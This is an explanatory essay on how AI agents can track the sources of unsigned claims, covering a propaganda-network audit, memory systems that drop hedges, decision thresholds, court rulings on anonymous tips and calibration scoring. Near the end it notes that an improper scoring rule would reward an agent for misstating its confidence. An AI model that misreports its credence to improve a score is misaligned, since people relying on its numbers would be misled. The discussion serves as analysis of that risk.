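False stories spread across many websites long before chatbots could search them. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time. Propagandists now do this on a much larger scale. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), an audit by the company NewsGuard, describes the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 sites that present themselves as news outlets. In 2025 the network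 published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims.

One such claim was that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month as they tried to cross the Tisza river into Hungary to avoid the draft. It came from a Russian operation that impersonates credible sources, and 11 Pravda sites repeated it. In April 2026, NewsGuard asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude a question that assumed the claim was true. Claude confirmed it and cited one of the 11 sites. It also linked to an article from the Russian state outlet RT, which gave a total of 45 deaths in the river.

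Because so many sites repeated the claim, a search was more likely to find one of them, and an agent looking for confirmation could then have found ten more that all led back to the same invention. The audit doesn't show that Claude believed the claim because of this repetition, since one page may have been enough. An agent could still have checked the source the claim named, and a search of Human Rights Watch's own site would have found no such report.

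## How claims lose their source in memory

Some claims start out with a known source, or at least a clear warning that the source is unknown, but lose that information when a person or program stores them and passes them on. The next reader then cannot trace the claim, even if the first reader could.

### How people lose track of a source

Psychologists call the way people work out where a memory came from, such as whether they saw a fire or read about it, "source monitoring". People usually infer the source from other details they recall, such as a voice or the look of a page, so they can get it wrong. Such mistakes may be one reason repeated statements seem truer. According to *The Trajectory of Truth*, people may forget where they first met a statement and credit it to another source, which makes it seem more credible. If so, the effect should grow as they forget the details, whereas under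 the main rival explanations it should fade.

A message that people had reason to distrust can also become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and two colleagues first noticed it among American soldiers in the Second World War, when an army propaganda film influenced opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They suggested that people forget the source sooner than the message. But in the later Yale experiment, most of the students could still name the sources after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people stop associating the message with its source. A student might still know that she had read something from *Pravda*, but no longer think of *Pravda* when someone asked her about submarines.

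Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) offered another explanation in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, after running 17 experiments. They treat the message and the reason for doubting it as two messages with opposite effects. If the two are about equally strong, they cancel out at first. If the doubt then fades faster, the original message gains influence.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They measured, in standard deviations, how far opinions moved between a first test and a later one. Positive numbers in the table mean movement towards the message's conclusion.

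| What people had read | Data sets | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The message, with a reason to trust it | 47 | −0.21 |
| The message alone | 17 | −0.11 |
| The message, with a reason to doubt it | 72 | +0.08 |
| No message | 13 | +0.08 |

On average, readers with a reason to doubt the message moved towards it no more than people who had never read it. They differed mainly from readers with a reason to trust the message, who drifted away from it.

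The effect was larger, at about 0.25, when readers learned the reason for doubt after the message and were able and motivated to think about the arguments. But the evidence is weaker for untrustworthy sources than for notes declaring the message false. Opinions moved 0.22 towards the message with such a note, and only 0.02 when the reason for doubt was the source. Even when readers learned about the source after the message, the change was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.21).

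In the 11 data sets that included a memory test, the sleeper effect was larger when fewer people remembered the reason for doubt. Those who didn't remember it may have forgotten it or just failed to connect it with the message, because someone who can't recall a source unprompted may still recognize its name. Either could undo a warning. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises the case of a reader who sees a news story with a "disputed" label, then believes it when a friend sends it to her without the label.

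None of this is evidence about language models. Agents can lose sources for a simpler reason, which is that a saved note may leave the source out. A later reader can then recover it only from a log or a copy of the original page.

### From an unsigned page to a flat statement

Suppose the agent that read the warehouse page summarizes it, saves a note and later messages a second agent, which writes the buyer's report. The claim might change as follows.

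| Step | Text | What the next reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The supplier's Rotterdam warehouse burned down on 3 March. | Who wrote it |
| Summary | An unsigned page says the Rotterdam warehouse burned down on 3 March. No other report found. | How the page looked and what else was on it |
| Saved note | Rotterdam warehouse reportedly burned down 3 March. | That the only source was one unsigned page |
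| Message | Supplier lost its Rotterdam warehouse on 3 March. | That the first agent had any doubt |
| Final report | The supplier's Rotterdam warehouse burned down on 3 March. | That no agent confirmed the fire |

The saved note had already lost the reason for doubt before the message dropped the last trace of it. The doubt could also have been missing from the start. An unsigned page doesn't usually state that it is unsigned, so the agent has to notice that there is no byline and write that down. A summarizer that only shortened the text would produce a flat statement without deleting any hedges.

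Few researchers have measured such losses. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, ran claims marked as unverified through ordinary summarizers and memory systems. Depending on the model, 10% to 13% of the summaries and 36% to 90% of the saved notes lost the warning. If the two losses were independent, the warning would survive both steps between 9% and 58% of the time.

Most of the other measurements come from one independent researcher, Alex Kwon. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. In one test, someone mentioned early in a conversation that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator, a role she later lost. If the conversation included the correction, both products stored her new role. If it didn't, both stored the old one as a plain fact, and an agent relying on the notes granted 69% of her requests with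 mem0 and 75% with LangMem. No one had tried to deceive the agent. The remark had once been true, and nothing in the note showed it might be out of date.

In a related test, both products always turned tentative remarks into confident statements, while a system that stored each remark word for word never did.

Naming a source in the note may not be enough to preserve the doubt. Kwon also gave five models a false note about Alice's role, worded in several ways. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference to how often four of the models acted on the note, but "recorded but never verified" stopped nearly all of them from acting on it. Most models treated "reportedly" like a plain assertion. If agents handle factual claims in the same way, "an unsigned page says" could be a weak warning, and the note should state that nobody has confirmed the fire. Kwon used invented office scenarios, so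 the result may not carry over to research tasks.

Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, found that the problem depends on the material. Lost hedges, attributions and similar qualifications accounted for 55% of the faulty notes made from conversational hearsay, but only 7% of those made from business email. These are shares of the faulty notes, so they don't show how often notes go wrong overall. Kwon also tried to catch such losses with word lists. On texts not used to build them, the lists found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. English has few ways to say "not" but many ways to attribute a claim, so a developer can't rely on a word list to detect that "according to a page with no byline" has disappeared.

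Even the step at which the doubt disappears can be hard to identify. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) describes a ten-session pilot that compared the original text with the agent's working note, and that note with the stored memory. An automatic check flagged nine losses of doubt at the first step and one at the second. But when Kwon read the ten working notes, nine still contained some sign of doubt, which suggests that most of the losses came later. None of these studies followed an ordinary factual claim from a web page to a final report.

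### Asking a model where its answer came from

While a conversation is still in a model's context, a user can ask whether an answer came from a document or from the model's own knowledge. Answering that question is the closest thing a model has to source monitoring. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Context or Knowledge* by giving four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The models usually credited the document if it named the capital, and their own knowledge if it was about something else.

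The researchers then altered the internal state that a model stores as it reads and writes. When they removed or replaced the document after the model had answered, its report about the source never changed. When they replaced the state from the question and answer with that from a run using a different kind of document, the report changed every time, even though the words of the question and answer were the same. So the models were relying on a trace left over from producing the answer, rather than rereading the document to see whether it supported the answer.

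An agent that saves only the text of its answer loses this trace. If another agent later asks where the warehouse claim came from, the model has only the note to work from. Afendulev and colleagues also don't establish that such reports are reliable in general, and an answer of "document" or "own knowledge" is much less useful than the address of a page.

### Knowledge in the weights

If a model correctly reports that an answer came from its own knowledge, the answer usually can't be traced any further, because the weights don't label facts by source. Finding where in the training data a model learned something is an open research question, according to *NanoKnow* (2026). A model can still produce a citation when asked, but the cited work may not exist. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier studies in which models invented 86% to 91% of the references they gave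 from memory.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model its sources along with the facts. They generated 100,000 short documents, each with an identifier and a mix of facts about two to four invented people. They trained a small model on all the documents, then taught it to answer questions about half of them and cite the right identifier. They then tested whether it could do the same for the other half.

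The position of the identifier mattered a great deal. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite new documents, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole text and not to each fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. For those correct answers, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time, which is impressive with so many documents to choose from but still means that more than half of the citations were wrong.

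The method also had drawbacks. The repeated identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Having the model recite the rest of the document before citing it worked reasonably well with a single identifier, but made its answers longer. Training also required several versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders.

Huang and colleagues extended the idea to real documents from Wikipedia, scientific papers and the open web, using titles as identifiers. Adding a title to the end of each document helped models cite passages they had memorized, but the models rarely connected a reworded fact with its title. The researchers therefore generated extra training text that restated the facts in different ways, and trained the models to link titles and facts in both directions. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2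 percentage points over adding titles alone. Citations were still improving when the extra text was 16 times as long as the original, so doing this for all of a large model's training data could be very expensive.

Both methods restrict a model to citing documents from its training data, so it can't invent a document but can still choose the wrong one. A correct title also doesn't identify the author. When web pages had no usable title, Huang and colleagues had a language model write one. The warehouse page could get its title this way, and a model could then cite it correctly without anyone knowing who wrote the page.

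### A record that keeps the doubt attached

An agent has much more control over its notes than over its weights. A useful record of the warehouse claim would need at least these fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's Rotterdam warehouse burned down on 3 March |
| Origin | Unknown; the page has no byline or publisher (address and saved copy attached) |
| Route | Found by web search, then summarized by the vetting agent |
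| Date | Read on 5 April; the page has no publication date |
| Credence | 0.26, up from 0.05 before reading the page |
| Reason | Specific but unconfirmed; no other report found; a rival could have planted it |

The credence is of little use without the route and the earlier figure. Suppose a second agent starts from 0.26, opens the same page and treats it as new evidence. If it applies the same likelihood ratio that took the first agent from 0.05 to 0.26, its credence will rise to about 0.7, even though neither agent has learned anything beyond what is on that page.

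The reason also has to be specific enough to check again, because one like "no other report found" might stop being true the next day. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* describes a memory that records the reasons for each verdict, so that an agent can recheck them before relying on the verdict. This method was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks in the main test, but it works only if the agent wrote the reasons down.

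Doubts recorded in a separate labelled field also survive shortening better than doubts in brackets. Kwon wrote 60 claims in both forms and had models compress them along with other notes, to as little as 12 words for eight notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt 30.3% of the time when it was in a labelled field and 14.4% when in brackets. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. The labels helped least when sources disagreed, so if a port notice contradicted the warehouse page, keeping two records would probably be safer than combining both sources in one.

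Even labelled fields often lost the doubt under these tight limits, so ordinary software, rather than a model, should copy them from step to step. Software can lose them too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a program that merged similar notes and rebuilt each record from a fixed list of fields. It silently deleted anything not on the list, including the number of earlier notes that supported the merged note. The developers now run an automatic test to check that such information survives.

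Keeping the original text is a further safeguard, because an agent can't know in advance which details it will need. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built a memory that searches summaries first and goes back to an unaltered log when they aren't enough. It answered 85.1% of questions correctly on a memory benchmark and processed 54% less text than a system that always read the log, which scored 87.3%. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), some existing products link every stored fact to its source, but one keeps no record of sources after it condenses its log.

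### What content credentials can prove

All these records begin when the agent finds the page, but content credentials can begin earlier, when someone creates a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, sets the standard for them. A credential lists how a file was made and edited, and a cryptographic signature ties that list to the file's contents. Software can then check who signed the list and whether anyone has altered the file since.

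A valid credential on a photo of the burning warehouse might identify the make of camera and show that someone later cropped the image, but it couldn't show that the building belonged to the supplier or that nobody had staged the fire. The signer may also be the company that made the camera or the editing software, not the person who used it. If the port authority signed a mistaken notice, the credential would still be valid, though the agent would at least know who had issued the notice and whom to ask for a correction.

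A missing credential is very weak evidence against a claim, because most web pages have none and a screenshot or careless copying can remove one. If an agent finds a credential, it should record who signed the file and whether it checked the signature.

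## When discounting throws away useful truth

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.26 to the warehouse fire still has to decide what to do. Suppose the manufacturer could reserve stock from a second supplier. If there was no fire, the reservation wastes one unit of money. If there was a fire and the manufacturer reserved nothing, the factory stops and the manufacturer loses nine units. An agent that ignored the page because it was unsigned would return to its prior of 0.05 and reserve nothing.

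### The credence at which it pays to act

Let *p* be the agent's credence, *F* the cost of acting on a falsehood and *M* the cost of ignoring a truth. Each cost counts only what the manufacturer loses compared with the better choice, so a correct decision costs nothing. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because the manufacturer pays *F* only if the claim is false. Ignoring the claim costs *pM* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

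*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For the reservation, *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, so the threshold is 0.1 and a credence of 0.26 is enough. The average loss is 0.74 from reserving stock and 2.34 from doing nothing.

Cancelling the supplier's contract is different. Dropping a sound supplier might cost nine units, while staying with one that has lost a warehouse might cost only one, since it can ship from elsewhere. Cancelling therefore makes sense only if the probability that the warehouse was lost is above 0.9, and here it is 0.26. Cancelling would cost 6.66 units on average, and waiting would cost 0.26.

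An agent's credence can be quite wrong without making its decision worse. Before the agent allowed for the possibility that someone had planted the page, it gave the fire a probability of 0.64, and at that credence it should still reserve stock and keep the contract. Discounting does damage only when it leaves the credence on the wrong side of a threshold, as it does for the agent that ignores the page and stays at 0.05.

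Under the same thresholds, with prior odds of 1 to 19, a page justifies the reservation if it is just over twice as likely to appear after a fire as without one. Cancelling the contract requires a likelihood ratio of 171. One unsigned page with a ratio of under 7 isn't enough, but three independent ones, with a combined ratio of about 306, could be.

### What a check is worth

The agent can also look for more evidence before it decides. A check that always revealed the truth would prevent every mistake, so its value equals the average loss from the best choice without it, which is 0.74 for the reservation and 0.26 for the cancellation. A site visit that added a loss of 0.5 would therefore be worth making for the reservation but not for the cancellation. Checks are most valuable when the credence is at the threshold, because the two choices then look equally good.

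Most real checks can miss things. Suppose the agent phones the supplier, which never invents a fire but admits to a real one only 70% of the time, for fear of losing business. If the supplier denies the fire, the agent's credence falls from 0.26 to about 0.095, just below the threshold. The agent then reserves nothing, and the manufacturer loses heavily if the supplier has hidden a fire. The call lowers the average cost from 0.74 to 0.70, so it is worth only 0.04.

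If the supplier admitted to only half its fires, a denial would leave the agent's probability of a fire at 0.15. The agent would reserve stock whatever the supplier said, so the call would be worth nothing. Asking the fire service, which has no reason to hide a fire, would be worth close to the full 0.74. For the decision to cancel, however, calling the supplier that admits to 70% of its fires is worth 0.18 of a possible 0.26, because an admission would justify cancelling.

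### Claims that carry their own proof

Readers can check some claims without trusting the source. If an unsigned page gives the factors of a large number, a reader can multiply them to see whether they are right. Quanta Magazine's *Mystery Math Whiz and Novelist Advance Permutation Problem* (2018) describes a harder example from 4chan, a message board where people usually post without names.

Episodes of the anime series *The Melancholy of Haruhi Suzumiya* had appeared in several orders. In September 2011 a fan asked how many episodes someone would have to watch to see the 14-episode first season in every possible order. Viewings can overlap. A three-episode series has six possible orders, which would take 18 episodes to watch separately, but the sequence 123121321 contains all six in nine. Mathematicians call such a sequence a superpermutation.

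Within an hour, an anonymous poster replied with an argument that the answer for 14 episodes was at least 93,884,313,611. It covered a series of any length *n*, for which the minimum could be no lower than:

*n*! + (*n* − 1)! + (*n* − 2)! + *n* − 3

Here *n*! means the whole numbers from 1 to *n* multiplied together. For three episodes, the formula gives 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, which the sequence above achieves.

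The mathematician Nathaniel Johnston found a copy of the post a few days later and thought the argument plausible but didn't check it carefully. Mathematicians then believed they already knew the exact answer, so a lower bound was not very interesting. In 2014 Robin Houston showed the accepted formula was wrong by finding a sequence of 872 symbols for six episodes, when the formula predicted 873. In 2018 the novelist Greg Egan proved a new upper bound that was close to the anonymous lower bound, and Johnston reminded his colleagues of the old post.

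Houston and Jay Pantone each verified the proof, which took a lot of work because the poster hadn't explained the key ideas clearly. They wrote it up with Vince Vatter and listed "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as first author. Pantone told The Verge (2018) that a proof has to convince a sceptical reader, and that this "doesn't rely on your identity being known."

The proof was as sound in 2011 as in 2018, but checking it seemed less worthwhile while everybody believed the old formula. A famous name on the post might have attracted readers sooner, but Quanta Magazine's account suggests that Johnston set it aside because of its subject, not its source.

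Proofs also differ in how much work they take to check. A short program can confirm that Houston's 872 symbols contain all 720 orders of six episodes, but someone has to follow the anonymous argument to confirm that no sequence can be shorter than its bound. A reader who can't follow it has to trust Houston and Pantone, whose names and reputations are known. An agent should check a proof if it can, whoever wrote it, and otherwise look for someone who has checked it. If it filters out unsigned pages before reading them, it will lose even the claims that can be checked without knowing who wrote them.

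### What courts accept from an unknown caller

Claims that only a witness could know are at the other extreme. Suppose the warehouse page adds that the night supervisor had switched off the sprinklers an hour before the fire. A satellite image might show a burnt roof, but it can't show who touched a switch. If no other record exists, the agent depends entirely on whether the writer was there and is honest.

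Police often receive such claims by telephone. In the United States, an officer may briefly stop someone only on "reasonable suspicion", which takes less evidence than a full search normally requires. Courts have had to decide when an anonymous tip is enough to justify a stop.

In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a call to the police in Montgomery. The caller said that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a certain time, drive a brown station wagon with a broken taillight to Dobey's Motel, and have about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers found the car and saw a woman leave the building empty-handed and get in. They followed her as she took the most direct route to the motel and stopped her just before she reached it. They found marijuana in a case in the car and, later, three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

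The majority called it a close case but upheld the stop. It reasoned that anyone could have described a parked car, but few people could have predicted where White was about to go, so the caller probably had inside knowledge of her affairs. Justice Stevens disagreed. He wrote that neighbours may know when a commuter leaves and where she is going without knowing what is in her briefcase, and that anyone who knew White well enough to bear a grudge could have made the same predictions. He seems right, because correct predictions make it unlikely that a caller was guessing but do much less to rule out someone planting a false accusation.

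The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously went the other way in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller had told the Miami-Dade police that a young black male in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three people there, frisked the one in the plaid shirt and took a gun from his pocket. The tip was true, but the Court held the search unlawful because the caller had predicted nothing the officers could test, so they had no good reason to believe the tip before they searched. The description helped them pick out the right person, but a tip also has to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality". Similarly, the supplier's real address on the warehouse page shows which building the writer means but doesn't show that it burned.

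The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that officers should also weigh the danger a tip describes, such as a bomb outside a courthouse. This is the reasoning behind the threshold formula. If ignoring a true warning is 999 times as bad as a needless search, a credence of 0.001 justifies the search. The Court refused to make an exception for guns, because anyone could then have an enemy searched with one phone call. It left open whether a bomb would be different.

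In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an emergency (911) call from a woman who said a silver Ford pickup had run her off the road and gave its licence plate. About 18 minutes later, an officer found the truck roughly 19 miles further south. Officers stopped it, smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it in the back. Five of the nine justices held that the call gave the police reason to suspect drunk driving. The caller claimed to have experienced the incident herself and seemed to have reported it soon afterwards, with little time to make it up. Emergency calls are also recorded and often traceable, so a liar would "think twice before using such a system".

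Scalia (2014), writing for the other four justices in *Navarette v. California*, replied that claiming to be an eyewitness doesn't make a story true, and that the caller had time to invent one while she stopped her car and dialled. Tracing deters only callers who know about it. For the same reason, Goldberg thinks accountability works only on writers who are aware of it.

The justices also disagreed about the value of a check. Officers had followed the truck for five minutes and seen no bad driving. Scalia thought this counted strongly against the tip, since someone drunk enough to swerve once would soon swerve again. The majority thought a drunk driver might take more care with a police car behind him. Such a check can miss a drunk driver, just as a call to the supplier can miss a real fire, and the justices in effect disagreed about how often it does.

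Scalia guessed that drunk drivers commit 0.1% of traffic violations, and thought the stop would be justified only if they committed at least one in 20. By the threshold formula, one in 20 is the right standard if missing a drunk driver is 19 times as bad as stopping a sober one. He didn't propose it as a general rule, but judges seldom make the trade-off so visible.

The caller in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Prado Navarette v. California* had apparently given her name. According to a footnote in the opinion, the defence didn't dispute that she identified herself on the recording. But neither she nor the dispatcher who took the call came to the hearing, so the prosecution didn't introduce the recording and the courts treated the tip as anonymous. An agent can lose a claim's source in a similar way when it saves the claim in a note without recording where it came from.

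### Grading the source and the content separately

Intelligence analysts can keep a doubtful report on file without acting on it, so they need a way to record how doubtful it is. Many armies use a two-part grade. A letter from A to E rates the source from "completely reliable" to "unreliable", and F means its reliability cannot be judged. A number from 1 to 5 rates the content from "confirmed by other sources" to "improbable", and 6 means its truth cannot be judged. The warehouse page might get F3, for a possibly true report from a source that nobody can assess. F isn't a worse grade than E, because it means the source has no record rather than a bad one.

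In practice, people treat unknown sources much like unreliable ones. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. In one task, he gave them only a report's source grade and asked how likely each content grade was. Ten treated the two grades as independent, as the army manual required. The other 27, on average, gave the three best content grades a combined chance of 36% when the source was "unreliable" and 33% when its reliability could not be judged. So they expected no better content grades from an unknown source than from an unreliable one, partly because they often expected a source graded F (reliability cannot be judged) to come with content graded 6 (truth cannot be judged).

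Samet also describes an army exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching letters and numbers, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. If officers base one grade on the other, the second grade adds little information.

In another task, the captains read that the enemy would attack one of two camps. A different report predicted the attack on each camp, and one report had the better source grade while the other had the better content grade. The captains chose the camp whose report had the better content grade in 72% of their choices, and in 78% two weeks later. When they estimated probabilities, lowering the content by one grade changed their estimates about as much as lowering the source by two.

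Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people from outside the field and got a different result. Both groups gave the two grades roughly equal weight when they judged how accurate or informative a report was, or whether they would use it. They gave the source grade more weight only when they judged trustworthiness. Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's concrete story about an attack may have changed how people used the grades.

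Neither study examined how likely a report from an F source was to be true. Samet left that grade out because he thought nobody could estimate it. But someone who has to act on the report needs a number, and the scale's wording is a poor substitute. One of Samet's captains took "not usually reliable" to mean a 15% chance of truth, and another took it to mean 70%. An agent that grades the warehouse page F3 should also state its credence of 0.26.

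A good source grade can mislead too. The CIA's *Collectors Role in Evaluation* warns intelligence collectors not to rely on a source's B rating, because the source may have lost access, changed motives or moved on to a subject they don't understand. An agent makes both mistakes if it discounts every unsigned page and accepts whatever a known publisher prints.

### How much fraud comes to light through tips

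Companies depend heavily on tips to find fraud by their own staff. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and internal audits uncovered 15%. Employees provided 55% of the tips and customers 21%, and 14% were anonymous. Anonymous tips therefore exposed about 6% of all the frauds. A company that ignored anonymous tips would have missed these frauds or found them some other way, perhaps much later.

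The study can't show how often anonymous tips are right. Every case in it was a real fraud, so accusations against innocent people would not appear. An investigator with an unsigned letter needs to know what share of such letters are true, but the study gives only the share of frauds that such letters exposed.

Even if only a small share of tips are true, an investigation might be justified, because a first look is cheap compared with a continuing fraud. ACFE puts the typical loss at $9,400 a month. Suppose a preliminary review costs $1,000 and would end a real fraud one month sooner. The company pays for the review whether or not the tip is true, so the review is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is greater than 1,000/9,400, or about 11%. If it would end the fraud six months sooner, a chance of 2% is enough.

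Organizations with a formal reporting channel also had a lower median loss per fraud, $100,000 compared with $150,000 for those without one, and their frauds lasted 11 months instead of 17. The channel may not explain all of the difference, since organizations that set one up may also keep better accounts and have stricter managers.

### When openness rewards the planter

An agent that acts readily on unsigned claims gives people a reason to invent them. The agent reached its credence of 0.26 by assuming that planters made up 5% of the possible sources. If rival bidders learned that buyers' agents reserve stock elsewhere whenever a page reports a fire, that share would probably rise. If it reached about 19%, with reliable writers still at 40%, the page would raise the agent's credence to only 0.1, too low to justify even the cheap reservation. The agent would have to ignore honest witnesses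 too, because it couldn't tell them from the planters.

One remedy is to count the encouragement of planters as part of the harm of acting on a falsehood. If each success for a planter leads to further fakes that do three units of harm, *F* rises from 1 to 4. The threshold for the reservation becomes 4/13, or 0.31, so 0.26 is no longer enough. The Court reasoned similarly in *Florida v. J.L.* when it considered what callers would do if it allowed an exception for guns. The drawback is that the agent then also rejects true reports.

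Before acting on an unsigned claim, an agent should ask who would gain from the action, and it should usually choose a response that doesn't benefit whoever may have planted the claim. Suppose a manufacturer's agent reads an unsigned report of a fire at a supplier. A rival supplier who invented the fire would profit if the manufacturer moved its order to him, but not if the agent called the fire service or reserved stock from a third company. Someone could also flood the agent with false claims to waste its time on checking, so it may need to limit how long it checks any one site.

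### Reject, believe or pass on

An agent often reports to people whose costs it doesn't know. Suppose it writes one report for two manufacturers, one deciding whether to reserve stock and the other whether to cancel its contract. The agent can leave out the fire, state it as a fact, or give its credence of 0.26 and explain that the only source is an unsigned page that nobody has confirmed. If both readers act on the report, the average costs are as follows.

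| What the agent does | Reader who may reserve stock | Reader who may cancel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the fire | 2.34 | 0.26 | 2.60 |
| States it as a fact | 0.74 | 6.66 | 7.40 |
| Passes it on with its status | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Passing the claim on with a warning that its source can't be traced does the least harm, because each reader can decide for herself how much evidence she needs. This works only if she notices the warning. If the second reader skims the report, remembers a fire and cancels, the agent might as well have stated the fire as a fact. The warning should therefore be in the same sentence as the claim.

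But the agent shouldn't pass on everything it reads. A list of 50 unlikely rumours would make the one that matters hard to find, so the agent can leave out any claim too unlikely to change what a reader would sensibly do.

Accusations against individuals need more care. The claim that the night supervisor switched off the sprinklers could get her fired even if the agent calls it unconfirmed. If someone planted the claim, that may be all they wanted. A false report would harm her greatly, but she has no say in the manufacturer's decision and the table doesn't include her. The agent should try to check such a claim before repeating it. If it can't, it should tell only someone who can investigate.

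## How to measure calibrated trust

An agent that gives the warehouse fire a probability of 0.26 helps a reader only if she can rely on its numbers. A developer can't check that from one fire, because 0.26 is consistent with the fire having happened or not. The developer has to record the probabilities the agent gives to many claims, find out later which claims were true, and compare the probabilities with the results.

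The comparison shows whether the agent's credences match how often the claims are true (calibration) and whether it gives higher credences to true claims than to false ones (discrimination). An agent can have either property without the other.

### Scoring 100 unsigned claims

Suppose a developer collects 100 unattributed claims, and 70 of them turn out to be true. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between credence and outcome:

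Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

*N* is the number of claims, *p*ᵢ is the agent's credence in claim *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better.

An agent that believes everything scores 0 on each true claim and 1 on each false one, which averages 0.30. Giving every claim a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, however many are true. Giving every claim 0.7 scores 0.09 on the true claims and 0.49 on the false ones, which averages 0.21, the lowest average possible with a single probability for every claim.

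Now suppose the agent can sort the claims, perhaps by checking a detail on each page. It gives 60 of them a credence of 0.9, and 54 of those are true. It gives the other 40 a credence of 0.4, and 16 of those are true. Its score is 0.15.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The developer groups the claims into bins by credence, finds the gap between average credence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps:

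ECE = Σ(*n*ₘ/*N*) × |*t*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

In this formula, *n*ₘ is the number of claims in bin *m*, *t*ₘ is the share of them that are true, and *c*ₘ is their average credence. A third measure, AUROC, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

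| What the agent does | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every claim | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gives every claim 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Gives every claim 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gives 60 claims 0.9 and 40 claims 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Sorts them the same way, but gives 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

An agent that gives every claim a 0.7 probability of being true is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the claims are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) use the same example in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* to separate calibration from accuracy. An agent could therefore pass a calibration test by doubting every unsigned page equally, without helping anyone decide which page to believe.

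That blanket doubt can lead to avoidable losses. Suppose an agent loses four units when it acts on a false claim and one unit when it ignores a true one, so that acting is worthwhile only above a credence of 0.8. The agent that gives every claim 0.7 never acts, and it loses 70 units on the true claims. The sorting agent acts on its 60 better claims and loses 24 units on the six false ones, plus 16 on the true claims it ignores, for a total of 40. If the threshold were 0.1, both agents would act on every claim and sorting would gain nothing.

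The agent in the last row of the table fails in the opposite way. It separates true claims from false ones just as well, but it is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than if it had assigned every claim a probability of 0.7.

ECE also depends on how the developer draws the bins. Suppose an agent assigns a credence of 0.6 to 50 claims, of which 80% are true, and 0.8 to another 50, of which 60% are true. It has ranked the two groups backwards. But if one bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, the average credence and the share of true claims are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, it is 0.2. The Brier score doesn't use bins, and here it is 0.24, worse than the 0.21 the agent would get by assigning 0.7 to every claim.

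### Why an honest credence scores best

A scoring rule is "proper" if an agent gets its best expected score by stating the credence it really has. To see that the Brier score is proper, let *q* be the agent's real credence and *p* the one it states. It expects a score of:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The agent's stated probability doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating its confidence makes the agent's expected score worse.

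Some reasonable-looking scoring rules encourage dishonesty. If the developer scored agents on the absolute difference between stated credence and outcome, rather than its square, an agent whose real credence in the fire was 0.26 would expect a penalty of about 0.38 for stating 0.26 but only 0.26 for stating 0. It would therefore do best to deny the fire. Under the Brier score, which uses the square, it expects a penalty of about 0.19 for stating 0.26 and 0.26 for stating 0, so it does better to state its real credence.

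### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Most calibration studies of language models measure a model's confidence in its own answers, which differs from its confidence in someone else's claim. They are still the best available evidence on whether a model's confidence estimates are informative.

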